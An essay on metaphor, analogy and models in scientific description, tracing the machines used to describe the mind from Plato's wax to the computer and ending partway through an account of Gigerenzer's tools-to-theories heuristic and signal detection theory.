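# Metaphor in scientific and philosophical description, and how technology shapes what counts as an explanation

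## What is a metaphor, and how does it differ from an analogy, a model and a theory?

A metaphor describes one thing in words that belong to another. Scientists and philosophers use metaphors as freely as poets do, especially when they write about things nobody can inspect directly, such as electric current, atoms or the mind. They have often described the mind in the vocabulary of machines, most recently that of the computer. Some writers treat metaphor as a convenient way of speaking, others think it steers research, and a few hold that people have no other way of describing anything.

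A reader who knows how an office or a hard disk works can infer a lot from the sentence "memory stores files". She can infer that a memory is a separate item with a clear boundary, that it is kept somewhere, and that it doesn't change while nobody consults it. Remembering would then mean finding the item and opening it, and forgetting would mean either that the file is gone or that the search for it failed. None of this is in the sentence itself; the reader infers it from what she knows about files, and some of it may be false of memory.

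The familiar thing, here the filing system, is the *source* of the metaphor, and the thing it describes, memory, is the *target*. Psychologists often call the source the "base". The *mapping* is the set of correspondences between the two. Here a file corresponds to a remembered event, opening the file to recalling the event, and a failed search to having a name on the tip of the tongue.

### Substitution, comparison, interaction

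On the substitution view, a metaphorical sentence replaces a literal one that the speaker could have used. "Memory stores files" would be a colourful way of saying that people can recall what they learned earlier. The comparison view is a special case in which the literal sentence states a likeness, so every metaphor is a shortened simile. On this view, "memory stores files" would mean that memory is like a filing system in certain respects.

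In *Metaphor* (1955), the philosopher Max Black proposed the interaction view as a rival to the two older views. The paper became widely known through its reprint in his 1962 book *Models and Metaphors*. Black objected that both older views make metaphor expendable, because if a literal paraphrase can say the same thing, the metaphor adds only ornament. He thought that the best metaphors do something a paraphrase cannot, and the interaction view was his attempt to explain what they do.

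Black's own later example, in *More about metaphor* (1977), is "Marriage is a zero-sum game". The hearer associates the word "game" with a small system of beliefs, in which a game is a contest between two opponents and one can win only at the other's expense. She builds a parallel system for marriage, in which two people struggle and each gains power, money or satisfaction only as the other loses it. Who gets his way over the holidays now looks important, while the pleasure the couple take in each other's company has no obvious place. This is what Black means when he writes that the maker of a metaphor selects, emphasises, suppresses and organises features of the target. The topic of marriage also affects how the hearer thinks about games. She picks out rivalry and ignores boards and dice, and her idea of a game may shift a little too. Black admits that "interaction" is itself a metaphor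 for what happens in the minds of the speaker and the hearer.

Black's most disputed remark was that it is sometimes more illuminating to say that a metaphor creates a similarity than that it reports an existing one. The philosopher Haig Khatchadourian objected that a speaker can draw attention to a likeness but can hardly create one. Black answered with the slow-motion appearance of a galloping horse. Nobody could see it before film cameras, yet it is a fact about horses, and it is part of the world once people have seen it. This reply makes his claim easier to accept but weaker, because the horse was already moving its legs in that order and the metaphor supplies a point of view. Black also denied that strong metaphors are true or false. He compared them with maps, which are correct or incorrect, and which a user can check for faithfulness and partiality.

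The weakness of this account is that Black gives no rule for which of the hundreds of associations "game" has the hearer will apply to marriage. He came close to giving one in 1977, when he described the two systems as having the same structure, with each property and relation in one matched to a property or relation in the other. But he added that the matches are "a mixed lot", some identities, some loose similarities and some further metaphors.

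### Structure-mapping

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) offered a rule for how people interpret an analogy, by which she meant a comparison such as "the hydrogen atom is like the solar system". The rule depends on a distinction borrowed from logic. An *attribute* is true of one thing, as in "the sun is yellow". A *relation* holds between two or more things, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". A *higher-order relation* holds between relations, as when the sun's attracting the planet *causes* the planet to revolve around it.

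1. Pair the objects of the source with objects of the target: sun with nucleus, planet with electron.
2. Drop the attributes. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
3. Try to keep the relations. If R(sun, planet) holds in the source, propose R(nucleus, electron) in the target.
4. Among the relations, prefer those that higher-order relations tie together into a system. Gentner calls this preference *systematicity*.
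5. Check the proposals against what one knows of the target, and throw out those that fail.

In *Flowing waters or teeming crowds*, Gentner and Gentner (1983) applied the scheme to water running through pipes, the comparison teachers most often use for electricity.

| Water in pipes (source) | Electric circuit (target) |
|---|---|
| pump or reservoir | battery |
| pipe | wire |
| narrow pipe | resistor |
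| pressure | voltage |
| rate of flow | current |
| narrowness | resistance |
| flow rises with pressure | current rises with voltage |
| flow falls with narrowness | current falls with resistance |
| water is wet, transparent, cold to the touch | nothing corresponds |

The last row shows the second step. The fact that electricity is dry does not refute the lesson, and a pupil who asked why the socket does not drip would have misunderstood it. The teacher wants the pupil to learn the two rows above that one, which together amount to Ohm's law (current equals voltage divided by resistance). For an ideal fluid, the match is mathematical: the difference in pressure along a pipe equals the rate of flow times a constant, just as the difference in voltage along a wire equals the current times a constant.

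Systematicity explains why people carry some relations over in an analogy and not others, which the first three steps leave open. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets. These facts are relations with the same logical form, yet people carry only the first over to the atom. Gentner's explanation is that mass belongs to a system. It enters the law of gravitation, F = Gmm′/R², along with force and distance, and it determines which body revolves around which. If the planet were the heavier of the two, the sun would revolve around it, whereas a change in the temperatures would require no other change in the system. The preference for relations that belong to a system also favours causal ones. If a lesson on why a house cools in winter compares heat to water, a listener might recall that a vessel of water can have a lid, or that water flows out of a vessel with a hole in it. Only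 the second fact, which contains a causal link, helps explain the cooling.

There is fairly good evidence that people interpret analogies this way. When Gentner asked people to explain comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb", they wrote mostly about relations, though they listed many attributes when describing each object on its own. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults also judge an analogy more apt and more sound when the two sides share a connected system of relations. In a later survey, *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes structure-mapping as the generally agreed core of the process.

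Gentner acknowledges a weakness of the theory in a footnote. Whether something counts as an attribute or a relation depends on how one writes it down. "The star is large" looks like an attribute, but it means that the star is larger than most stars, which is a relation. She stipulates that only comparisons between things inside the domain count as relations, and that the notation should follow how people think of a situation. So a psychologist must decide how someone represents the source before using the rules to predict what that person will infer.

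### From metaphor to theory

On Gentner's account, most metaphors are analogies. When Romeo calls Juliet the sun, he means that she appears above him and brings him hope, not that she is gaseous. But some metaphors rest on a shared attribute ("she's a giraffe", of someone tall), and many mix the two kinds, so metaphor is the wider and less regular category. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, concedes that metaphor and analogy are hard to tell apart, but distinguishes them by how much the speaker spells out. Someone who offers an analogy lists the similarities, whereas someone who says "heat is a fluid" leaves the list open.

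The philosopher of science Mary Hesse explained in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) why an open list of similarities can be useful to a scientist. Her example was the picture of a gas as a collection of tiny billiard balls, in which the balls are the source and the gas molecules are the target. She sorted the features of the source into three groups, using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The *positive analogy* is what source and target share, such as mass. The *negative analogy* is what they do not share, such as colour, which balls have and molecules lack. The *neutral analogy* is everything about the balls that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out for the molecules. Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann's *Models in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of whether molecules, like balls, present the same effective target area when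 they collide. Researchers can test each item in the neutral analogy by experiment, and the result moves it to one of the other two groups.

Hesse also asked when a scientist may reason from known similarities to an unknown one. She required that some of the similarities be observable, that the features within the source be causally connected, and that no essential feature of the source be known to be absent from the target. In her simplest example, someone wonders whether there are people on the moon. The earth and moon are both round, but people need air and the moon has no atmosphere, so the inference fails.

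Her demand for observable similarities is probably too strict, since mathematicians and physicists have reasoned well from shared form alone. But form alone can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour flock together, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too. A shared structure supports an inference only if it is relevant to the conclusion.

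The gas also shows how metaphor, analogy, model and theory differ. Calling a gas a crowd of billiard balls is a *metaphor*. Stating which properties and relations the balls and the molecules share gives an *analogy*. A physicist who then imagines perfectly smooth, perfectly elastic balls in a box, and calculates how hard they strike the walls, has built a *model*, a stand-in that is simpler than any gas and in some respects false of it. The *theory* is the set of general statements about the molecules themselves, with no reference to billiard balls, from which she can derive how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume and temperature. These statements are that the molecules move at random and that their average energy rises with temperature.

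People judge metaphors, analogies, models and theories by different standards. They judge an analogy by how far its source and target agree and whether the agreement is relevant, a model by how well it helps them predict and explain what they observe, and a theory by whether its statements about the target are right. Some philosophers blurred these distinctions by treating a model for a theory as just another theory with the same equations. *Models, Analogies, and Theories* uses examples from physics to argue that this puts too much weight on form. It is also not settled whether a finished theory can do without the analogy behind it. Field theory in electrodynamics no longer needs the elastic tubes that once helped physicists picture it, which suggests that analogies are temporary aids. Hesse, however, thought that theoretical terms get their meaning by metaphorical extension of ordinary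 ones, and she later applied this view to language in general.

### Conceptual metaphor

The metaphors discussed so far are things a speaker says on a particular occasion. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson used the word for a standing habit of thinking about one domain in terms of another, which they called a *conceptual metaphor*. Particular phrases are signs of the habit. English speakers talk of spending an afternoon, saving ten minutes or wasting a morning, and ask whether a meeting was worth the time. Lakoff and Johnson see in these phrases a single mapping of time onto money, in which hours correspond to sums of money and using an hour badly corresponds to squandering money.

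Most of these phrases are usually called *dead metaphors*, expressions that began as metaphors but that speakers now understand without thinking of the source. Black rejected the label, writing that a dead metaphor is no more a kind of metaphor than a corpse is a kind of person. He instead sorted expressions into the extinct ("muscle", from the Latin for a little mouse), the dormant ("obligation", in which a reader can still recover the idea of being bound) and the active, and only the active ones interested him. For Lakoff and Johnson the worn phrases matter most, because everybody may use a mapping without noticing it. The disagreement depends on whether someone who says "I wasted an hour" is in any sense thinking about money. The phrase alone cannot settle this, and psychologists have tried to test it.

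### Four claims that often run together

Writers who say metaphor is important to science may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The mildest claim is that metaphors help discovery, and there is little doubt that they sometimes do. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley noted that a charged hollow sphere exerts no electrical influence inside itself, just as a hollow shell exerts no gravity inside itself. He correctly proposed that electrical force, like gravity, falls off with the square of the distance. A different metaphor misled the nineteenth-century physicists who likened atoms to tuning forks and searched the light from heated elements for musical harmonics. Explaining that light took quantum theory. Someone who accepts that metaphors help discovery can still discard a metaphor once the result is in, whether it proved right or wrong.

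A stronger claim is that metaphors shape thought, so that people who use different sources reach different conclusions about the same target, rather than reasoning in some other way and borrowing the words afterwards. Gentner and Gentner tested this with electricity. They asked 36 students who knew little physics what happens to the current when a circuit has two batteries or two resistors, connected one after the other or side by side. Water is a good guide to batteries because two tanks side by side stand no higher than one, so neither the pressure nor the current rises. It is a poor guide to resistors, since two narrow pipes sound like twice the obstruction. Picturing a crowd passing through gates gives the right answer for resistors, since two gates side by side let more people through, but the crowd has no good counterpart for a battery. Only fifteen of the students kept to one picture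 throughout, seven with water and eight with crowds. Those who thought of water did better on batteries, and those who thought of crowds did better on resistors. These students had chosen their own picture. In a second experiment, with eighteen students, the researchers assigned it, and those who learned about a crowd of mice again did better on resistors side by side than those who learned about water. The samples are small, but the errors are hard to explain as just a habit of vocabulary.

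A metaphor can shape thought without being indispensable. A student misled by the picture of electricity as flowing water can still learn Ohm's law and calculate with it. Black's claim that some metaphors are indispensable is about what a literal paraphrase would lose. One can accept this claim for only a few metaphors, or for a young science but not a mature one.

The last claim is that all description is metaphorical. The essayist Thomas Carlyle asked what language is "but metaphors, recognized as such or no longer recognized", and the critic I. A. Richards called metaphor the "omnipresent principle of language". If they are right, metaphor as a whole is indispensable, although any particular metaphor might still be replaced by another. But even if many metaphors are indispensable, it does not follow that all description is metaphorical, and "the cat is on the mat" could still be literal.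 Black was enthusiastic about metaphor but did not accept the claim as it stood. A reader of the sentence "Men are verbs, not nouns" knows immediately that "verbs" is not meant literally, and no dictionary definition of "verb" includes men. He allowed that a deeper argument might overturn this everyday distinction between the literal and the metaphorical, but thought that anyone making it would first have to explain why the distinction works as well as it does.

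## Which machines have been used to describe the mind, and is the familiar list accurate?

Many books and articles about the brain list the machines people have taken it for. The list usually begins with water or clockwork, goes on to the telegraph and the telephone exchange, and ends with the computer. Writers tend to use it to argue that people in every age mistake their newest machine for a picture of the mind, and that we are doing so again with the computer. This argument depends on the list being accurate, though whether past failures count against the computer is a separate dispute.

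### Wax, water and clockwork

The oldest famous comparison is to a block of wax, a tool with no moving parts. In Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates imagines such a block in the soul. People press their perceptions and thoughts into it as they would press a signet ring, and they remember a thing for as long as its imprint lasts. Socrates uses the wax to explain why memory differs from person to person. Soft wax takes and loses an imprint quickly, hard wax takes and loses one slowly, and dirty wax takes only a blurred one. He also uses it to explain some mistakes, such as greeting a distant stranger as a friend after matching a new perception to the wrong imprint.

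But people also make mistakes when they are not perceiving anything, as when someone adds seven and five and gets eleven. Socrates cannot explain this with wax, so he tries an aviary, where a man reaches for one of his birds and catches another. Socrates soon finds fault with the aviary too.

For millennia, people in the West believed that a fluid or spirit in the nerves moves the body, as the zoologist Matthew Cobb (2021) describes in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*. By the 1630s anatomists knew that the heart was a pump, and René Descartes proposed a hydraulic mechanism like the one that moved statues he had seen in Parisian parks. In his *Treatise on Man* the nerves are the pipes and the cavities of the brain are the tanks. An object that strikes the sense organs can move a limb, just as a visitor to the gardens could move a statue by stepping on a hidden plate. Descartes could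 therefore describe a movement that follows a stimulus without anyone deciding to move. He left decisions to an immaterial soul, which he placed among the tanks like the engineer who looks after the fountains.

The hydraulic picture was specific enough to test, and when experimenters cut nerves, they found none of the fluid it required. Cobb reports that this left them at a loss. In the 1670s the microscopist Jan Swammerdam suggested that whatever travels down a nerve might resemble a vibration travelling along a plank, but he couldn't say how that would work.

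Writers compared the body to clockwork while hydraulic comparisons were still in use. Descartes ends the same treatise by comparing the body's movements with those of a clock, which follow from the arrangement of its weights and wheels, and Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by calling the heart a spring and the nerves strings. A clock carries out a long, orderly sequence with nobody inside it, and anyone can open the case to see how it works. According to an essay on the site of the German testing company TÜV SÜD, the anatomist Nicolaus Steno advised his colleagues in 1665 to treat the brain as a machine and take it apart to see how it works. Neuroscientists still follow this advice. The clock comparison doesn't explain how an animal responds to its surroundings, such as by turning its head when it hears a noise, because a clock goes through the same motions whatever happens around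 it.

### The telegraph and the telephone exchange

Engineers developed the electric telegraph in the late 1830s, and within a few years people were describing nerves as the body's telegraph and the telegraph as the country's nervous system. Some meant the comparison literally. The inventor Alfred Smee wrote in 1850 that in animal bodies "we really have electro-telegraphic communication".

The German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz took the comparison between nerves and telegraph wires further. In 1863 he pointed out that the same wire can ring a bell, explode a mine, decompose water or move a magnet, depending on the apparatus at its end. He suggested that all nerves might likewise carry one kind of signal, and that a person might see light or hear sound because the brain interprets the signal differently according to where it arrives. A known feature of telegraph wires suggested something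 about nerves that nobody had established, which is how Hesse thought a neutral analogy should work.

The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal compared a single nerve cell to a telegraph in 1894. The branching dendrites and the cell body receive currents, the long axon transmits them, and the branches at its end distribute them. But in the same lecture he explained why the telegraph was a poor model of the whole brain. A grid of wires that cannot gain new lines or stations is rigid, while the brain is malleable, above all as it develops, and people can improve it by mental exercise.

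By then a more flexible machine was available, the telephone exchange. A telegraph wire joins two fixed places, but in an exchange every subscriber's line ends at one board, where an operator can connect it to any other line or keep the caller waiting. The statistician Karl Pearson compared the brain with an exchange in *The Grammar of Science* (1892), as did the philosopher Henri Bergson in *Matter and Memory* (1896), who wrote that the brain's role is "to allow communication, or to delay it". The comparison helps a reader picture the same sensation leading to different actions on different days, which is hard to do with a fixed wire.

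Bergson and Pearson drew different conclusions from the telephone exchange. Bergson noticed that an exchange adds nothing to the calls it connects, and inferred that the brain does not manufacture pictures of the world. Pearson imagined a clerk who had spent his whole life inside the exchange and knew the customers only from what came down the wires. He thought everybody is in that position with regard to the outside world. The word "exchange" alone does not determine which of these inferences a reader will draw. Black's account of metaphor leaves that gap, which Gentner's rule was meant to fill.

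The telephone exchange only partly meets Cajal's objection, because an operator chooses among existing lines, while Cajal wanted a network that grows new ones. Cobb adds that switchboards lack even simple feedback loops, in which a device's output returns to it as input. In *The historical context of the computer metaphor of the brain*, the sociologist Natasha Abrahams (2018) points out that the telegraph and the telephone both pass on information, and that comparing the brain to either explains little about where the information comes from. An exchange also needs an operator to choose which plug goes into which socket, and if that operator is inside the head, we still have to explain the operator's mind.

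### Looms, computers, holograms and the internet

In *Man on His Nature* (1940), the physiologist Charles Sherrington compared the waking brain to a much older machine, an "enchanted loom" where millions of flashing shuttles weave a pattern that keeps dissolving. Unlike the exchange, the loom conveys activity all over the brain at once, with an order that never settles. But a real loom leaves cloth behind and follows a design that someone has set up, which is presumably why Sherrington called his enchanted. The image describes waking up well, but a physiologist would struggle to derive a measurement from it.

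The exchange had more influence on later descriptions of the mind. In 1922 the psychologist Leonard Troland called for a "wiring diagram" of the "telegraphic system" that runs from the retina to the brain. By 1949 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch was proposing to treat the anatomy of the nervous system as the wiring diagram of a computing machine and each neuron as one of its relays. Computers had a memory and a stored list of instructions, which exchanges lacked, so psychologists could describe thinking as a series of steps.

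The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was already working on machines that learned to recognise patterns in the 1950s, so Abrahams's claim that the computer metaphor leaves no room for learning is too strong. A narrower complaint about wiring is easier to defend. Walter Pitts, who had worked with McCulloch, observed in 1955 that no nerve cell is destined to connect to another particular cell. Instead, cells of one type in one area connect, roughly, to cells in another area. Even an exact wiring diagram may not be enough to explain behaviour. A circuit of about thirty neurons in the lobster's stomach can produce radically different behaviours, and very different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Cobb concludes that a diagram needs a theory as well, and he recommends looking for one in small networks like the lobster's before attempting the human brain.

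Two later comparisons offer a different answer to the worry about rigidity. In 1969 the neuroscientist Karl Pribram suggested that memory works like a hologram. Each fragment of a holographic plate can reproduce the whole image, though less sharply, which could explain why brain damage seldom removes one memory and leaves the rest intact. Some researchers have since compared the brain with the internet, whose many units each do their own computing and whose connections can change. Both comparisons make the brain seem sturdier than it is. Engineers designed the internet to keep working after losing key parts, but damage to a particular area of the brain can end a particular ability. Neither comparison has caught on widely, and Cobb uses the hologram as a warning that new technology does not always bring insight.

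### Checking the familiar list

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version of the list in his 1984 Reith Lectures on BBC radio. An unimpressed reviewer in The Spectator (1984) repeated most of it and said that people who want to call the brain a computer should be left to do so. The list also appears on a web page of classic texts, under the title of a later Searle address, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* Searle recalls that in his childhood everyone assured him the brain was a telephone switchboard. He says that Sherrington thought it worked like a telegraph system, that Freud often compared it to hydraulic and electromagnetic systems, and that Leibniz compared it to a mill. He has also been told that some ancient Greeks thought it worked like a catapult.

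A second version of the list reached a large audience through *The empty brain* (2016), an essay by the psychologist Robert Epstein. He took it from *In Our Own Image* (2015) by the artificial intelligence expert George Zarkadakis. Its six entries are clay into which a god breathed a spirit, hydraulics, automata with springs and gears, electricity and chemistry, the telegraph, and the computer. Searle's and Epstein's lists share hydraulics, the telegraph and the computer. Searle attributes the hydraulic metaphor to Freud, whereas Epstein attributes it to the ancient believers in bodily humours. For the telegraph, Searle names Sherrington and Epstein names Helmholtz.

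The catapult is the easiest entry to remove from the list. Searle offers it as hearsay and names no Greek who made the comparison. Barrett, Pollet and Stulp (2015) quoted the passage in *Evolved biocultural beings (who invented computers)* to argue against a psychologist who had called digital computation the only game in town. They kept the words "I am told" but dropped "some of", which made the claim about the Greeks in general. They don't cite an ancient text either. One may exist, but nobody should repeat the claim without citing it.

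Including Leibniz's mill in the list is a more serious error, because Leibniz was arguing for the opposite of what the list suggests. In section 17 of the *Monadology*, which he began in 1714, he asks the reader to imagine a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing against one another and "never anything by which to explain a perception". Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine.

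Leibniz uses a mill because a visitor can go inside it, and he does not claim that the brain resembles one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind*, the mill argument is his most famous argument against the possibility of materialism. In *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, the philosopher Stewart Duncan finds it unclear how the argument works. Some readers think it depends on our inability to explain perception mechanically, others on the unity of the perceiving subject. On any of these readings Leibniz is a critic of mechanical models, so Searle, himself a critic, had no reason to list him among the people misled by them. Leibniz does borrow a word from machinery in the next section, where he calls souls and other simple substances "incorporeal automata". He means that they are the source of their own actions, and he still holds that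 they have no parts.

Epstein's entries also have problems. He traces the theory of humours to the invention of hydraulic engineering in the third century BC. But Hippocrates, whom Abrahams credits with teaching the theory, lived from about 460 to 370 BC, so the engineering came too late to inspire it. The biblical story of clay and spirit doesn't describe a machine, and it concerns where people came from more than how they think. Descartes held that the human *body* is a machine but denied that the reasoning mind is one. In the passage that Cobb quotes, Helmholtz compares telegraph wires with nerves, which is a narrower claim than comparing a telegraph with the brain and easier to defend. Epstein also writes that the mathematician John von Neumann "stated flatly" that the nervous system is "prima facie digital". "Prima facie" means "at first sight", and von Neumann later suggested in the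 same book that processes in the nervous system may change from digital to analogue and back.

With these entries corrected, much of the list is still reasonable. Serious investigators did model nerves or brains on fountains, telegraphs, telephone exchanges and computers, usually while the machine was new or newly impressive. But the rule that people choose the *latest* technology has plenty of exceptions. Wax tablets were not new in Plato's day. Looms were ancient when Sherrington compared the brain to one in 1940, seven decades after the telegraph had crossed the Atlantic. If Sherrington also compared the brain to a telegraph, as Searle reports without a reference, he was again choosing an old machine.

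### Do old machines go away?

Epstein expects the computer metaphor to be "cast aside" like all those before it. Abrahams similarly writes that the computer entirely superseded the switchboard. On this view, each new metaphor replaces the last, and nothing of the old one survives.

That is roughly true of hydraulics as a theory of the nerves, since no physiologist still looks for the fluid. It is much less true of the way scientists write. In 2014 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene described consciousness as information circulating in a "dense switchboard of cortical neurons", some sixty years after the computer supposedly replaced the switchboard as a model of the brain. Troland wrote of a telegraphic system in one sentence and its wiring diagram in the next. People still speak of the "impression" a thing made on them, a word that also means a mark pressed into a surface. Physicists described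 electricity in words borrowed from water, such as "current" and "flow", so anyone who explains the brain electrically uses some hydraulic language too. Cobb notes that this pulls thinking about the brain back towards the hydraulic picture.

Freud used several machines to describe the mind. Searle associates him with hydraulics, but in 1925 he also compared the mind with a child's toy, the mystic writing-pad, which consists of a wax slab under a thin sheet. Lifting the sheet clears the writing from the surface but leaves the strokes in the wax below. Freud used the toy to explain how people can be open to new perceptions and still keep old memories. A sheet of paper cannot do both because it fills up. His wax is recognisably Plato's, but he adds a second layer that solves a problem Plato had not raised. Freud also recognised a limit to the comparison, since the toy cannot restore erased writing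 from within, whereas memory can bring back what it has stored.

The historian of psychology Douwe Draaisma traced such comparisons from wax tablets to computers in *Metaphors of Memory*. Abrahams cites his point that the telegraph and the telephone both encourage people to think of the brain as the "central office" or "control room" of the body. Replacing the telegraph metaphor with the telephone therefore keeps the idea of a central office and adds the ability to reroute calls.

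The essay on TÜV SÜD's website describes the machines as layers, each adding to our understanding and making new experiments possible. It also says the telegraph metaphor waned in the 1870s, which is hard to reconcile with Cajal's use of it in 1894 and Troland's in 1922. "Layers" may be too tidy, because some comparisons, like the hologram, added little, but it fits the record better than "replaced". Researchers seem to give up a mapping as a whole when part of it fails badly, but keep using the parts that didn't fail.

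### What writers actually compared the mind with

A list of famous comparisons reflects its compiler's choice of a few well-known writers. Two research teams have instead counted comparisons.

Dedre Gentner and the psychologist Jonathan Grudin searched *Psychological Review*, one of the main American journals of psychology, for metaphors for the mind or some part of it (*Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors*, 1983). They read every article in the first issue for 1894, for 1905, and for every tenth year after that through 1975. Of the 68 articles in these nine issues, 48 contained such metaphors. Gentner and Grudin recorded 265 metaphors and sorted them by source.

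| Kind of source | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System, physical, mathematical or artificial | 80 | a band-pass filter; serial iterative operations |
| Conventional, with the source forgotten | 71 | "mental health"; "intellectual growth" |
| Space, or objects moving in it | 61 | something hiding in the background of consciousness |
| Living creature | 23 | ideas that struggle with one another |
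| Nervous system | 16 | wider ideas that short-circuit smaller ones |
| Unclassifiable | 14 | |

Metaphors of ideas as creatures and of the mind as a space dominated the first three issues, from 1894 to 1915. Creature metaphors then became less and less common and spatial metaphors somewhat less common, while systems metaphors rose from five in those issues to become the largest group. The number of neural and conventional metaphors hardly changed. The total number of metaphors fell in the middle of the century, then rose to its highest level. Gentner and Grudin connect the fall with behaviourism, whose followers reported data and avoided talk of the mind's inner workings. They date the fall to between 1925 and 1945 in this conference paper, but to between 1935 and 1955 in the abstract of the journal version, *The Evolution of Mental Metaphors in Psychology* (1985).

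Their explanation of the rise of systems metaphors draws on Gentner's idea of systematicity. An early author wrote that memory moves more easily from a name to a person than the other way, as a fish swims more easily downstream. The comparison explains little beyond that one point. In 1955, by contrast, Frank Restle proposed a formula for learning, θ = r/(r + i), where r is the number of relevant elements in a situation, i is the number of irrelevant ones, and θ is a constant for how fast someone learns. If three elements are relevant and one is not, θ is 0.75; adding two more irrelevant ones lowers it to 0.5. This one assumption yields many connected predictions. It is debatable, though, whether a formula like this is still a metaphor, and if it isn't, part of the trend is a shift from metaphor to mathematics.

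The sample is small, and each part of an extended metaphor counts as a separate entry. William James's 1905 description of an idea that meets a resisting idea, moves under its own momentum and overcomes an obstacle produced three entries, so one author who favored extended metaphors could skew the results for a decade. The broad trend probably holds anyway, and it is evidence against the popular list. American psychologists had telegraphs and telephones between 1894 and 1915, but the sample from those years contains only five metaphors based on systems of any kind. They mostly described ideas as animals or as things in a room. However, one example from 1925 to 1945 compares the nervous system to a switchboard, which supports Searle's memory of his childhood.

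Taylor Bolt and Lucina Uddin (2025), in *The Brain is…*, made a much larger but much narrower count of present-day usage. They searched about five million biomedical articles for sentences of the form "the brain is a …" or "the brain is the …". A language model turned each phrase into a long string of numbers, with similar numbers for phrases with similar meanings, and a second program grouped the phrases whose numbers were close. The researchers read the 26 groups, discarded five that made no sense, and merged two that meant the same, leaving 20.

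The largest group describes the brain as an energy-demanding organ, with 461 cases. The next largest describe it as a complex, dynamic system (301), a complex network (277), a heterogeneous organ (257) and a control system (160). "Computer" or "information processor" is one group and "prediction machine" is another, but neither is in the top five. Other groups are clearly literal, such as the brain as a lipid-rich organ or a common place for cancers to spread to. The paper gives three different totals for the phrases about the brain: 4,357, 4,375 and 4,836. The difference between the first two looks like a typo, but the third does not, so any percentage based on these totals is approximate, though the order of the groups is unaffected.

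Bolt and Uddin ran the same search for the heart, lungs, liver, kidneys, pancreas and stomach. Writers call most of these organs complex or dynamic too, but only the brain drew such varied analogies. Comparisons with computers and prediction machines cluster in psychology journals, while biochemists write about fats. More than half of the phrases date from 2020 or later, so the count cannot show whether one metaphor replaced another.

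The search results do not show that the computer metaphor has lost its hold. The search excluded similes such as "the brain is like a computer". It also did not pick up neuroscientists who write that cells *encode* a face or that a region *processes* sound but never state what the brain is. Among the phrases whose section of the article Bolt and Uddin could identify, just over half came from introductions, where authors justify their approach. Authors do not need to state a metaphor there if everyone in their field already takes it for granted.

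## How does a research tool become a theory of the mind?

Anyone who had seen a fountain or a telephone exchange could compare the brain with it, but many theories of the mind since the 1950s draw on the work of psychologists themselves. They describe people as unconsciously doing what psychologists do at work, such as testing hypotheses or running a program. In *From Tools to Theories*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) argued that this happens because researchers tend to model the mind on their own research tools, a pattern he called the *tools-to-theories heuristic*. A heuristic here is a way of finding ideas that is less strict than a logic but more structured than a lucky guess.

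### Discovery and acceptance

The pattern has two steps.

1. *Discovery.* Researchers who use a tool every day come to think of the mind as working the way the tool works.
2. *Acceptance.* Their colleagues take the theory seriously once they use the tool too.

Gigerenzer uses "tool" to mean anything scientists use to evaluate theories, including physical instruments such as clocks and methods such as statistical tests. He applies his claim to one group of theories about cognition, not to science as a whole.

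Philosophers of science had usually separated how a scientist gets an idea from how she tests it. Karl Popper thought only the testing was open to logical analysis, while others held that scientists arrive at theories by generalising from data. Gigerenzer suggested that scientists can also get the idea for a new theory from the methods they used to test an earlier one.

Statistics makes a good case study because psychologists adopted it long after mathematicians invented it. Bayes's theorem dates from 1763, and astronomers were using significance tests in the nineteenth century, yet experimental psychologists showed little interest in such methods before 1940. By the early 1950s, half the psychology departments at leading American universities required graduate students to learn statistical inference, and by 1955 more than 80% of the experimental articles in leading journals used it. If the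 mathematics alone were enough to suggest a theory of the mind, someone could have proposed one at any time, but if researchers need daily practice with the tool, such theories should be rare before about 1955 and common afterwards.

### Signal detection theory

Suppose a woman has to say whether she heard a faint tone. From the early nineteenth century, psychologists explained answers like hers by a threshold. She hears the tone only if it is strong enough to cross that threshold. A second kind of threshold was how much two tones must differ before she can tell them apart. The psychologist Edward Titchener treated these smallest noticeable differences as the elements of the mind and counted about 44,000 of them.

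In 1954 the psychologists W. P. Tanner and John Swets proposed a theory without a threshold. *Statistical Decision Theory* (Ashby and Wenger, 2023) sets out its standard form. The nervous system is noisy, so the listener has some sensation of loudness even in silence, and its strength varies from trial to trial. The strengths on silent trials form a bell curve, and those on trials with a tone form a second bell curve with the same width but a higher average. The two curves overlap, so a middling sensation could have come from either kind of trial. She therefore has to choose a *criterion*, and she says "yes" whenever the sensation is stronger than the criterion.

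If there was a tone, her "yes" is a *hit* and her "no" is a *miss*. If there was none, her "yes" is a *false alarm*. The hit rate is the share of the tone curve that lies above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the silence curve that lies above it. From these two rates a researcher can work out how far apart the curves are, in standard deviations. This distance is called d′ ("d-prime"):

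d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1.

| | Cautious listener | Liberal listener |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 84% | 93% |
| False alarms | 16% | 31% |
| z(hits) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| z(false alarms) | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Criterion, in standard deviations above the average for silence | 1.0 | 0.5 |
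| Correct answers, if half the trials have a tone | 84% | 81% |

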